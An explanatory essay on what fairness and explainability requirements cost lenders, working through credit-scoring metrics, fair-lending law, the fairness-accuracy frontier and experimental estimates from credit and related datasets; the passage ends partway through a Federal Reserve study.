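# What fairness and explainability requirements cost: measurements from lending and related fields

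## How lending models are judged and what counts as a cost

A credit scoring model is a formula that uses what a lender knows about an applicant to estimate their chance of repaying. US lenders began using these models decades ago, relying mostly on records from three national credit bureaus and on logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the applicant's characteristics and converts it into a probability using a fixed curve. Lenders now use machine learning models, which capture more complicated patterns, to decide hundreds of thousands of applications a week, according to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023).

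Governments may require a lender to show that its model does not put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, and to tell refused applicants why it refused them. Some critics would also limit lenders to models that a person can read. Each of these requirements narrows a lender's choice of models, so it may make lending less accurate or less profitable. The apparent size of the loss depends a good deal on how researchers measure it.

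### From application to decision

The lending model of Upstart, a US online platform, is unusually open to view because the company agreed in 2020 to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine it as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) describes how it works. An applicant enters the purpose and size of the loan, a name, a birthdate and an address, and Upstart pulls a credit report. Upstart lends through partner banks, and it rejects applicants who don't qualify under any bank's minimum conditions, such as a lowest acceptable credit score. For everyone else, the model predicts the chance of default and the chance of early repayment, which costs the lender interest. A pricing engine converts these predictions into an annual interest rate. Upstart makes an offer if that rate is below the ceiling of at least one eligible bank,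 and otherwise declines the application.

Suppose the model predicts a 15% chance of default and the pricing engine calculates an interest rate of 24%. A bank would lend if its ceiling were 30%, but not if it were 20%. Many lenders use a simpler rule and approve everyone whose predicted chance of repaying exceeds a cut-off.

Where should the cut-off lie? Let C be the interest a lender earns per euro lent to someone who repays, and B the average share of the loan it loses on someone who defaults. Lending one euro to an applicant who repays with probability p then brings in, on average,

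pC − (1 − p)B,

which is positive when p > B / (B + C). Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, set C at 0.2664. They assumed that 55% of defaulters eventually pay back everything, that 10% pay back nothing, and that losses on the rest spread evenly between those extremes, which makes B 0.275 on average. With those numbers it pays to lend to anyone with a better than 51% chance of repaying. A lender that earns 10% and loses 60% on a default would need 86%. Money figures from one kind of lending therefore carry over poorly to another.

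### AUC, KS and profit

Most studies report how well a model ranks applicants, not monetary results. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen repayer a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Another common measure, KS, is the largest gap, across all score cutoffs, between the share of repayers and the share of defaulters who score above the cutoff.

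Neither measure converts to money at a fixed rate, as a ranking of ten applicants shows. Eight will repay (R) and two will default (D). The lender makes a €1,000 loan to each of the six applicants to the left of the slash, and earns or loses the average amounts given above.

| Ranking, best score first | AUC | KS | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model: RRRRRR / DRDR | 0.81 | 0.75 | €1,598 |
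| Extra error below the cut-off: RRRRRR / DDRR | 0.75 | 0.75 | €1,598 |
| Extra error at the cut-off: RRRRRD / RRDR | 0.75 | 0.63 | €1,057 |

There are sixteen pairs of one repayer and one defaulter, so each extra misranked pair lowers the AUC by a sixteenth. A misranking below the cut-off doesn't change profit, because the lender refuses both applicants, but one at the cut-off makes the lender accept a defaulter instead of a repayer, which reduces profit by a third. KS differs between the two cases only because the largest gap happens to be at the cut-off in this example.

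AUC and profit are also only loosely related in real data. Across seven credit datasets, Kozodoi and colleagues found that the two measures ranked models similarly, with a correlation of 0.80, but sometimes differed widely on the effect of a fairness method. One method raised AUC by 0.82% but cut profit by 10.6%, and another lowered AUC by only 0.45% but cut profit by 27%. This is probably partly because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and a method that shifts scores up or down can move many applicants across the cut-off without changing their order much. The profit formula also magnifies the losses somewhat, because it subtracts the interest forgone on each refused applicant who would have repaid. Refusing such an applicant instead of accepting them therefore lowers the calculated profit by twice the interest on the loan.

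### Refused applicants leave no record

A lender learns whether someone repays only after lending to them. The data for building and testing a model therefore come from people whom an earlier model or a loan officer already judged safe. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that testing a model on accepted borrowers overstates how well it will perform on all applicants. They had a sample of loans that a lender had approved at random, which lenders rarely produce, and found that tests on previously accepted clients gave misleading results by comparison.

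Lenders can guess how refused applicants would have behaved, which is called reject inference. The 2024 study found only modest gains from using these guesses to build models. Correcting the evaluation helped more, raising profit by about 8% when the lender used the corrected figures to decide what share of applicants to accept.

A model with smaller disparities will often approve people whom the old model refused, and the lack of repayment records for those people makes the cost of fairness hard to estimate. Relman Colfax's 2022 report under the same title notes this problem for Upstart. If an earlier model wrongly marked safe applicants as risky, the report explains, the error never shows up in the data, and it weakens both the current model and any alternative to it. If many refused applicants from a disadvantaged group would have repaid, studies on accepted loans overstate the cost of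 approving more of them. If loan officers had refused them for good reasons that the data do not record, the studies understate it.

### What "fair" can mean in a formula

Here, s is an applicant's score (the predicted chance of repaying), t is the cut-off, Y is 1 for someone who would repay and 0 for someone who would default, and G is the applicant's group, A or B. Most statistical definitions of fairness derive from one of three conditions.

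Equal approval rates, also known as independence or demographic parity, means that the lender approves the same share of each group:

P(s > t | G = A) = P(s > t | G = B)

Equal error rates, also known as separation or equalised odds, means that defaulters slip through equally often in both groups and that repayers suffer a wrongful refusal equally often:

P(s > t | Y = 0, G = A) = P(s > t | Y = 0, G = B)
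P(s ≤ t | Y = 1, G = A) = P(s ≤ t | Y = 1, G = B)

Equal calibration means that a score carries the same meaning in both groups. Of the people with a score of 0.8, four in five repay, whichever group they belong to:

P(Y = 1 | s = p, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | s = p, G = B) = p

Sufficiency at a cut-off, a looser criterion related to equal calibration, requires only that approved borrowers repay at the same rate in every group.

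These conditions conflict when groups repay at different rates. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants from group A will repay, and 60 of 100 from group B. A model that predicts repayment perfectly makes no errors in either group, and a given score means the same chance of repayment in both, but it approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B. To equalise those rates, a lender would have to refuse some applicants who would repay or approve some who would default.

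Kozodoi and colleagues argued in 2021 that equal error rates suit lending best, because a default harms the borrower as well as the bank, and equal approval rates could lead to more defaults in the poorer group. The choice mattered less in their data than the theory suggests. When they compared borrowers under 25 with older ones, models with smaller gaps in approval rates nearly always had smaller gaps in error rates too (a correlation of 0.95). On average, the unconstrained models satisfied sufficiency better than any of the eight fairness methods did, so lenders get much of it without adding a fairness constraint.

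### What the law requires

The two main US fair-lending laws are the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers housing and home loans, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which covers all credit. Together they prohibit discrimination based on characteristics such as race, sex, religion, national origin and age. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the duties fall on institutions that lend to consumers, not on firms that only sell credit scores. Examiners from the financial regulators visit lenders to check compliance without waiting for a complaint.

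Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. A lender commits it, even without hostility, by putting race into a model as a variable or by including a close proxy, a variable that predicts default solely or largely because it tracks race. The ban on disparate treatment rules out some of the simplest remedies for unequal outcomes. Several methods in the research literature set a different cut-off for each group or reverse borderline refusals for one group only, and a US lender that used race or sex in this way would break the law. A cost estimate for such a method may therefore describe something that lenders cannot lawfully do.

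Disparate impact concerns practices that are neutral on their face. Courts and regulators have analyzed it in three steps. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its credit regulation in 2026, but Black and colleagues note that this does not settle what the 1974 statute prohibits.

1. Does the model put a protected group at a material disadvantage? The usual yardstick for approvals is the adverse impact ratio (AIR), the group's approval rate divided by that of the comparison group.
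2. Does the model serve a legitimate business need? Predicting who will repay normally qualifies.
3. Could another model serve that need with a smaller disparity? If such a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) exists, the lender may not keep using the original.

In the example of perfect foresight, the AIR is 60/80, or 0.75. US employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. This is the "four-fifths rule", which Kozodoi and colleagues mistakenly attribute to the credit statute. Relman Colfax used a stricter threshold of 0.90 for Upstart and reported that many financial institutions do the same internally. A ratio under the threshold prompts a search for an alternative but does not prove a violation. Outside mortgages, lenders seldom know an applicant's race, so Relman Colfax estimated it from surname and address. Such estimates add further error to most US figures.

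Cost becomes a legal question at the third step, because an alternative model usually scores a little worse on the measure the lender trained the original to maximise. Neither the statutes nor the courts have fixed how much worse is too much.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also gives refused applicants a right to know the specific reasons for the refusal. Lenders state these reasons, such as "too many recent applications for credit", in an adverse action notice. They must do this however complex their model is.

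The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan among the "high-risk" uses of AI. The duties for these uses include risk management, data governance and human oversight, but they set no limit on gaps in approval rates. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amending regulation postponed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Evidence of what they cost lenders in practice will not be available before then.

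### Readable models and explanations after the fact

One way for a lender to meet a demand for reasons is to use an interpretable model, meaning one whose whole calculation a person can follow. The classic example is a scorecard, which adds points for years in the same job and subtracts points for a missed payment. The lender then compares the total with a cut-off. The reasons for a refusal are the lines on which the applicant lost the most points.

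The lender can instead keep a complex model, perhaps hundreds of decision trees added together, and run a separate method afterwards to estimate how much each characteristic contributed to the score. This post-hoc explanation doesn't reduce accuracy because it leaves the predictions unchanged, but it takes computing time and may be wrong. FinRegLab, which tested such tools with researchers at Stanford, found that some gave reliable information about key aspects of a model's behaviour, but no single tool did best on every regulatory task. An interpretable model avoids the risk of a wrong explanation, but its simpler form may make it less accurate.

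Complex models are also harder to test for fairness. Relman Colfax could check Upstart's input variables one at a time for proxies, but not the combinations that the model forms internally, so it suggested that Upstart keep considering more interpretable designs.

### The cost of a constraint

The cost of a requirement is the performance of the baseline model, which the firm would use without the requirement, minus the performance of the best model that meets it. Anyone measuring this cost has to choose a baseline, a metric and a level of strictness, and each choice can change the answer severalfold.

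The baseline is the easiest part of the comparison to get wrong. A researcher may start from a model that can use every variable in a dataset, including some that no lender could lawfully use, and then part of the measured cost comes from a ban that already applies. Compliance staff have often already removed variables from a lender's current model, so using it as the baseline leaves out the cost of removing them. And if nobody tuned the baseline carefully, the search for a fairer model can turn up one that is better on every measure, mostly because the baseline was weak.

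Whether a fairer model performs worse can depend on the metric. Upstart judged its models on a measure that combined default with early repayment. Relman Colfax's final report in the series (2024) notes that a potential fairer alternative was essentially indistinguishable from the baseline at predicting default alone.

How strict a requirement is depends on the threshold it sets. With loans of €1,000 and the same average gains and losses as before, the lender with perfect foresight makes 140 good loans and earns €37,296. The table shows the cheapest way for this lender to reach each ratio.

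| Required AIR | Cheapest change | Correct decisions | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | – |
| 0.80 | Approve 4 defaulters from group B | 98% | €1,100 (2.9%) |
| 0.90 | Approve 12 defaulters from group B | 94% | €3,300 (8.8%) |
| 1.00 | Refuse 20 repayers from group A | 90% | €5,328 (14.3%) |

Moving from the four-fifths rule to the monitor's threshold triples the cost. The cheapest way to reach full equality no longer helps anyone in group B. The lender instead turns away good customers from group A, because losing a repayer costs slightly less than approving another defaulter. Assuming perfect foresight also exaggerates the cost, because every additional approval in group B is then a certain default. Real models are much less sure about the applicants just below the cut-off, many of whom would repay.

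## Why a fairness constraint can cost profit, and when it does not

The last example assumed perfect foresight, but real lenders know only each applicant's chance of repaying. Suppose a repaid loan earns €10 and a default loses €40. A loan to someone who repays with probability p then earns, on average,

10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40,

which is positive when p is above 0.80. Each group has 100 applicants, and the lender's model sorts them into three bands.

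| Chance of repaying | Average profit per loan | Applicants in A | Applicants in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | €7.50 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.85 | €2.50 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.70 | −€5.00 | 20 | 50 |

With no fairness constraint, the lender approves the top two bands, 80 people in A and 50 in B. It earns €775, and the AIR is 50/80, or 0.625. The next table shows the cost of raising that ratio, first when the lender may treat the groups differently and then when it must treat people with equal scores the same.

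| Required AIR | Cheapest change | Profit lost | Profit lost with equal treatment of equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Refuse 17.5 from A's middle band | €43.75 (5.6%) | €144 (18.6%) |
| 0.90 | Refuse all 20 in A's middle band, approve 4 from B's bottom band | €70 (9.0%) | €241 (31.0%) |
| 1.00 | Refuse the same 20, approve 10 from B's bottom band | €100 (12.9%) | €350 (45.2%) |

(The half applicant disappears if every number doubles.)

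The cheapest way to reach a ratio of 0.80 is to refuse profitable applicants in A and approve nobody new in B. With 80 approvals in A, the lender needs 64 in B, so it is 14 short. Each extra approval in B reduces the shortfall by one and costs €5. Refusing someone in A's middle band costs €2.50 and reduces the shortfall by 0.8, or €3.13 for each approval the lender no longer needs in B. Refusals stay cheaper until the middle band runs out. The next people in A cost €7.50 each to refuse, so at stricter ratios the lender starts approving people in B instead. The result depends on how far the marginal applicants are from breaking even. Those in A are five percentage points above the break-even chance of repayment, while those in B are ten points below it.

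So a rule written as a ratio might not increase lending to the disadvantaged group. A regulator who wanted 14 more loans in group B would have to require them explicitly, and they would cost the lender €70.

The cheapest route is also unlawful in the US. Refusing people in A who have a 0.85 chance of repaying while approving people in B with the same score is disparate treatment. If the lender must treat equal scores equally, its only useful option is to lend to part of the bottom band in both groups. To reach 0.80, it must approve 41% of that band at random, or about 21 people in B and 8 in A. This more than triples the cost, although nobody loses a loan. A real lender has more options because it can change the scores by changing the variables in its model.

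### What better data does to the cost

The lender's old model gives all 50 people in B's bottom band a 0.70 chance of repaying. Suppose rent records show that 15 of them have a 0.84 chance and the other 35 have a 0.64 chance. The old estimate was correct on average but did not separate the two groups. With these records, the lender approves the 15 and earns €2 on each. Profit rises to €805, and the AIR rises to 65/80, or 0.81.

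The lender's €30 gain came from the data rather than from fairness, and a lender that cared only about profit would have wanted the data too. Compared with the new baseline, an AIR of 0.80 costs nothing, 0.90 costs about €19 and equal approval rates cost €37.50, again assuming that the lender may treat the groups differently.

A constraint can still change which data are worth buying. An unconstrained lender would pay at most €30 for the rent records. A lender that has to reach 0.80 would pay up to €73.75, because the records also save it the €43.75 that the constraint would otherwise cost. If the records cost €50, only the constrained lender would buy them, and the constraint would cost it €20, the difference between the price and the €30 the records add to profit.

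Better data can also widen the gap. If the new records had instead split A's bottom band into ten people at 0.86 and ten at 0.54, profit would again have risen to €805, but the AIR would have fallen to 0.56.

### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Each row of the cost table shows the most profit the lender can make at a given AIR, and these points form a frontier. A lender on the frontier can improve either profit or AIR only by giving up some of the other, while a lender inside it can improve both. New data can move the frontier.

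The general theory comes from four economists, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*. They judge a model by its average error in each group, e_A and e_B. One model dominates another, marked here with a prime, if

e_A ≤ e_A′, e_B ≤ e_B′ and |e_A − e_B| ≤ |e_A′ − e_B′|,

with at least one of the three strictly smaller. The frontier consists of the error pairs that no achievable pair dominates.

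The shape of the fairness-accuracy frontier depends on two models, the one that predicts best for group A and the one that predicts best for group B. If each group has a lower error than the other under its own best model, the inputs are *group-balanced*. The frontier then only trades accuracy for one group against accuracy for the other, so nobody who values both fairness and accuracy could defend a change that raises both groups' errors. If the same group has the lower error under both models, the inputs are *group-skewed*, and past a certain point the only way to narrow the gap in errors is to predict worse for both groups. Inputs can be group-skewed when the data describe one group more precisely than the other.

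Liang and colleagues found a clear case of skew in the records of 48,784 hospital patients. Even the model that was best for Black patients misclassified 4.2% of them, more than twice the 1.9% rate for white patients. In 101,766 records of diabetes patients, by contrast, men and women both had error rates of about 39% whichever group the model favoured, and there was almost no trade-off.

Lending may well resemble the first case. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) note in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups. In the worked example, group B's large undivided bottom band represents this noisier signal. But the match with the theory is loose, because disparate impact law compares approval rates rather than errors. Liang and colleagues cover that situation in an extension that uses different measures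 for fairness and accuracy.

*Algorithm Design* (2026) also considers a regulator who controls a model's inputs but lets the firm choose the model. In the published version, a complete ban on using group identity as an input makes the regulator worse off when inputs are not group-skewed, however much weight the regulator puts on fairness. US law imposes roughly that ban on lenders. The last column of the cost table gives an idea of how much a ban can add to the cost of meeting a fairness target.

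All of this assumes that the lender knows the population exactly. Fallah and colleagues study a lender that must estimate one linear model for both groups from a limited number of borrowers. The estimated model nearly always lies inside the frontier. Part of its expected shortfall comes from noise in the outcomes and is inversely proportional to the number of borrowers observed. The rest arises when the lender must also estimate how applicants' characteristics vary within each group, and it grows with the square of the difference between the two groups' true formulas.

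Estimation error can raise one group's errors while lowering the other's, so a lender that aims for a particular balance between the groups may miss it even if its overall loss is small. When the groups differ a lot, collecting repayment data on similar numbers of borrowers from each group can reduce the overall loss, but estimation error can still affect the groups differently. Fallah and colleagues therefore advise checking the effect on each group as well as the total.

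Limited data also make it hard to tell whether a lender is on the frontier. *Inference for an algorithmic fairness-accuracy frontier* (Molinari and Liu, 2025) developed statistical tests for this, including one for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Model multiplicity means that many models can be about equally accurate but make different predictions for particular people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) gave an early formal account and found that the choice among such models can affect some groups more than others. Two models that each get 80% of decisions right may make mistakes about different people, so one may approve more people in group B than the other.

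In lending, much of this freedom comes from applicants on whom the lender would roughly break even. If 14 people in B's bottom band had had exactly a 0.80 chance of repaying, the lender could have reached an AIR of 0.80 at no cost. The cost is small near the break-even point but rises quickly further below it. Suppose there are ten applicants for every percentage point of repayment chance. Approving everyone within one point below break-even costs €2.50 in total. Approving everyone within four points costs €40, which is sixteen times as much for four times as many changed decisions. A finding that small improvements in fairness are nearly free is therefore weak evidence that large ones are too.

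*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) drew a legal conclusion from multiplicity. Unless a company has happened on the least discriminatory of all the equally accurate models, a better one exists, and with some effort the company can almost certainly find one. Whether that is right depends on how much room there is, which Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out mathematically. They score a model by

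U = TPR − λ·FPR,

where TPR is the share of repayers it approves, FPR is the share of defaulters it approves, and λ is the weight on the second kind of error. An alternative with equal approval rates and no loss of U exists if and only if the current model scores at or below

U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (BR₁ − BR₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of repayers and defaulters, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the groups' repayment rates, with BR₁ > BR₂.

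In the worked example, about 88 people in A and 80.5 in B would repay. With λ set so that U is proportional to profit, the threshold corresponds to a profit of €1,610. The lender earns €775, which is below the threshold, so in theory it could equalise approval rates without losing profit, but the cheapest way it can do so costs €100.

Both figures are correct. The theorem covers every possible set of decisions, including those that a lender could make only if it already knew who would repay. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable model can't produce all of these. Their result refutes a firm's claim that equal approval rates are mathematically incompatible with its current performance, but it does not establish that the firm has the information to achieve both.

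Their experiments test how much fairness can be improved in practice. They trained 100 models at a time on random resamples of the data, picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates and tested it on fresh data. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the chosen random forest (an average of many decision trees) had a gap about one percentage point smaller than the average candidate's, and its U was 0.012 higher. With logistic regression, the gap narrowed by 1.7 points, but U fell by 0.019. On a small German credit dataset that had little disparity initially, the search produced no statistically significant improvement. These gains are modest, but random retraining is about the simplest search one could run. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, recommend comparing whole families of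 models first, and they apply this approach to US mortgage data.

Searches for a fairer model can also mislead. The random forest that looked fairest during selection was the fairest of its batch on fresh data only 37% of the time. Anyone who can write an arbitrarily complicated rule can also produce a spurious alternative, such as one that approves exactly the people who repaid in the old data and the same share of each group in the new data. This rule has perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no disparity on the second, but it is useless for the next applicant. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask how a proposed alternative would perform in future, which requires some judgement about whether the model is reasonable.

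### Is the trade-off a myth?

The lender in the example approves everyone it expects to profit from and refuses everyone else. A fairness constraint that changes even one of these decisions makes it grant a loan that loses money on average or refuse one that makes money. Under any definition of fairness, the constraint therefore lowers expected profit, unless it affects only people exactly at break-even. *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, by the Oxford law professor Cofone (2025), makes the most sweeping denial, arguing that no general trade-off exists, which is plainly wrong for this kind of firm.

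Cofone would reply that some definitions have accuracy built in. Equal error rates, for example, require a model to recognise good borrowers equally well in both groups, but a model can meet that requirement by recognising them equally badly. The example lender approves 84% of the applicants in A who would repay and 57% of those in B. Given the information it has, the cheapest way to equalise these shares is to refuse everyone in A's middle band and approve nine or ten people from B's bottom band. That costs €97, almost as much as equalising approval rates. The same problem arises more generally when a model's inputs are skewed by group.

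Biased labels are a much better argument that a fairness constraint need not reduce profit. A model learns to predict whatever someone recorded, which may not be what the firm cares about. Cofone's example is a hiring model that scores applicants by their similarity to current employees. If the records are biased against a group, a model can predict them accurately and still misjudge the group's members. In *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019), Blum and Stangl proved that under several kinds of bias in the training data, requiring a model to recognise qualified people equally often in both groups recovers the best possible model of the true population, so the constraint improves accuracy.

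A fairness constraint can appear to reduce accuracy only because the model is scored against biased data. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, showed that the same model can face a trade-off on biased data and none on an ideal distribution. They proved that such a distribution always exists, but the actual population may not resemble it. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, includes a real dataset on school performance with both biased and unbiased labels. As models trained on the biased labels became fairer, their accuracy fell when measured against the biased labels but rose when measured against the unbiased ones. The methods that did best against the biased labels did worse against the unbiased ones.

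A fairness constraint corrects for biased data only if it leads the firm to accept more of the people whom the data underrate, and a ratio that the firm can meet by refusing others may not do so. Suppose the people in B's bottom band have a 0.82 chance of repaying, but faulty records put it at 0.70. Each of them would earn the lender €1. The lender doesn't know this, so to reach an AIR of 0.80 it takes the option that looks most profitable on its records and refuses 17.5 good applicants in A. Its actual loss is €43.75, and the error in its records stays hidden. Even at full equality, where it approves ten of the underrated people, it loses €40.

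Bias is also likely to be a smaller problem in repayment records than in hiring or school grades, because a missed payment is a fact rather than a judgment. If a group repays less often because of past discrimination, the lender still loses the money, although the cause matters for deciding who ought to bear the loss.

Fairness can most clearly be improved without a trade-off when the baseline is poor. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) examined US property tax assessments using 26 million home sales in 2,844 counties. Assessors usually work from sparse data, which pulls their estimates towards the local average, so owners of cheap homes pay too much tax and owners of expensive homes too little. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used regression-based valuation models. The others most often gave the reason that their current methods worked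 just as well, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. When the researchers simulated models with more information about each property, accuracy usually improved, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time.

That is strong evidence about property taxes, but it transfers poorly to loan approvals. A perfectly accurate assessment is also perfectly fair, because everyone then pays tax in proportion to the value of their home. In lending, accuracy and fairness can improve together for a while, as they did with the rent records, but even a perfectly accurate lender would approve the two groups at different rates whenever they repay at different rates.

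Finally, a study can miss a trade-off if it measures something other than what the firm is trying to maximise. Everyone in the worked example is more likely than not to repay, so a model built to maximise accuracy would approve all 200 applicants. Compared with maximising profit, this would raise the AIR from 0.625 to 1 and accuracy, the share of correct decisions, from 70% to 84%. A researcher who reported only accuracy would conclude that fairness brought a large gain, and would miss the 45% fall in the lender's profit.

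## Accuracy and profit lost to fairness constraints in experiments

Researchers usually estimate how much accuracy or profit is lost to a fairness constraint by building models on old records with and without the constraint and comparing how well they would have performed. The estimated losses run from almost nothing to more than half of a lender's profit. They depend on how strict the constraint is, but also on the choice of model, the method of complying and the assumed cost of a default.

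### Profit on seven credit datasets

Kozodoi and colleagues ran the broadest test in lending. Their seven datasets range from 1,000 to 307,511 applicants, of whom 4% to 33% defaulted. The protected group, people under 25, made up 2% to 20% of each dataset. The researchers built models on 60% of the records and tested them on the rest. As a baseline, they used four techniques to build scoring models without a fairness constraint.

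The table compares the average results of eight fairness methods with that baseline. The error-rate gap measures how much the age groups differ in how often a model refuses people who repay and approves people who default. A minus sign in the last column means the gap widened.

| Method | How it works | Change in profit | Reduction in error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice remover | Penalises the model in training if its predictions track age | −4.3% | 9% |
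| Meta fair algorithm | Trains the model under a minimum ratio between the groups | −7.3% | −21% |
| Disparate impact remover | Alters the inputs so that they no longer reveal age | −10.6% | 5% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Trains the model against a second one that tries to guess age from its output | −13.9% | 3% |
| Reweighting | Resamples the training data to weaken the link between age and repayment | −23.0% | 61% |
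| Platt scaling | Recalibrates the scores for each group separately | −27.0% | −108% |
| Reject option classification | Reverses borderline decisions in favour of the young | −30.7% | 75% |
| Equalised odds processor | Adjusts cut-offs to equalise the groups' error rates | −59.7% | −11% |

Three of the eight methods lost money and also widened the gap, including the equalised odds processor, which is designed to close it. No lender would knowingly choose such a method, so the average loss across all eight, 22%, is a poor estimate of what a constraint costs. A better estimate comes from the models that no other model beat on both profit and fairness, which Kozodoi and colleagues identified from the results of all the methods.

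On the resulting curve, a lender could bring the error-rate gap below 0.2 by giving up 4.91% of its profit on average, or less than €0.01 per euro lent. Closing the gap completely cost more than 35% of profit.

A gap of 0.2 is still wide. For example, a model with this gap could refuse 10% of older repayers and 30% of younger ones, and approve 50% of older defaulters and 30% of younger ones. Errors can also cancel out in this measure. If a model predicts worse for young people, refusing a larger share of their repayers and approving a larger share of their defaulters, the gap can be zero. The researchers also drew the curve from test results, so it shows the best models in hindsight. A lender that had to choose a model in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

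The curve also depends heavily on the assumed return of 26.64% and the average loss of 27.5% on a default, which make a default cost about as much as one good loan earns. Because the profit formula also subtracts the interest forgone on refused repayers, approving someone who repays with probability p raises the calculated profit if

2 × 0.2664p > 0.275(1 − p), or p > 0.34.

In all seven datasets, even the average applicant is far above that figure, so a lender could approve everyone, which would treat both age groups identically and make the error-rate gap zero. By the study's formula and default rates, that lender would earn about 74% as much as one with perfect foresight, averaged over the datasets. No real model has perfect foresight, so approving everyone would cost at most 26% of the best real model's profit. The 35% is therefore only the lowest cost among the models that the eight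 methods produced, and a lender could have reached a gap of zero for less.

This works only because the formula assumes that lenders lose so little on defaults. If the lender earned 10% on a good loan and lost 60% on a bad one, approving everyone would lose money on four of the seven datasets. A lender with thin margins would have to close the gap mostly by refusing people, or lose a lot of money closing it by approving them.

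### The same reduction in disparity at different prices

The accuracy a lender loses to a fairness requirement can depend more on how it complies than on how strict the requirement is. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) compared two ways of repairing a decision tree built on 1,000 German loans, after a statistical test had detected a difference between its approval rates for men and women. After either repair, the test no longer detected a difference. Removing the applicant's account status and rebuilding the tree lowered the AUC from 0.839 to 0.673, while keeping the original tree and recording every applicant as having no telephone lowered it only to 0.833.

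The evidence that the telephone fix removes the disparity with little loss of accuracy is thin. The researchers measured the AUC on the same loans they had used to build the tree, and with only 310 women in the data, a test can easily miss a real disparity. When they counted each default as twice as costly as a refused repayer, fixing the stated purpose of the loan did better than the telephone fix. The baseline was also weak. A tree with slightly different tuning settings had an AUC of 0.887 and showed no such disparity, so a lender that had tuned its model better would not have needed a fix.

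Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, found a similar spread using a single method, which sets a separate cut-off for each group without changing the trained model. Narla applied it to eight prediction tasks in fields from criminal justice to farm lending. In one task, the models predict which of 18,692 law students will pass the bar exam. The method almost eliminated the gap between racial groups in predicted pass rates, but the loss of accuracy varied widely.

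| Model | Gap in predicted pass rates | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.329 → 0.010 | 0.148 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.342 → 0.014 | 0.159 |
| Random forest | 0.336 → 0.012 | 0.010 |

All three models used the same data and faced the same constraint, so the data and constraint alone do not determine the loss. A study that tested only gradient boosting would have reported a loss sixteen times as large as one that tested only a random forest.

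The accuracy losses of 16 points in one case and one point in the other can't be attributed to fairness alone, because the comparison changed the models' cut-offs as well as adding fairness constraints. The baseline models predicted a pass whenever they estimated the chance at above 50%, which is the right rule for maximising accuracy. The constrained models used cut-offs that maximise *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of passing students and the share of failing students that a model identifies correctly.

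Suppose 90 of 100 students pass. Predicting that everyone will pass is 90% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%, because it identifies none of the students who fail. A model that correctly identifies three-quarters of those who pass and three-quarters of those who fail scores 75% on both measures. Switching from the first model to the second lowers accuracy by 15 points, even without a fairness constraint. Narla acknowledges that separating the effect of the objective from that of the fairness constraint would take an unconstrained model with the same objective, which the study did not include.

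The random forest's small loss may be partly due to the same procedure. Narla chose the cut-offs on the training data, which random forests tend to fit almost perfectly. Many different cut-offs then look equally good, and the one chosen may hardly change the forest's decisions about new people. On a small dataset of school results, cut-offs chosen this way widened the random forest's gap between girls and boys from 0.235 to 0.363. When Narla chose them on records that had not been used to train the forest, the gap fell to 0.007.

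On data from Lending Club, a US online lender, a fairness ratio improved in a way that no lender would accept. Gradient boosting flagged people in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as people in the highest. Separate cut-offs for each income group brought the ratio down to 0.97, but raised the share flagged from under 4% to about 40% in every group, when only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Here too, part of the change comes from the switch to balanced accuracy.

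### Separate cut-offs for lower-income areas

A study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia avoids several of these problems. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *One Threshold Doesn’t Fit All*, used a random sample of US credit records from 2000 to 2021. They predicted whether a person would fall at least 90 days behind on any account within two years. Because the records cover people's debts to all lenders, the sample includes people whom a particular lender would have refused. The researchers always tested their models on a later period than the one they had used for training, and they judged constrained and unconstrained versions by the same objective:

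profit = approved repayers − 4 × approved defaulters.

The protected group was people living in neighbourhoods where the median income is below 80% of the surrounding area's. With a single approval cut-off for everyone, XGBoost, a gradient boosting model, approved 85% of the borrowers who repaid in lower-income neighbourhoods and 91% of those in other neighbourhoods. The researchers then lowered the cut-off only for lower-income neighbourhoods until the two shares matched, which reduced simulated profit by about 0.6%.

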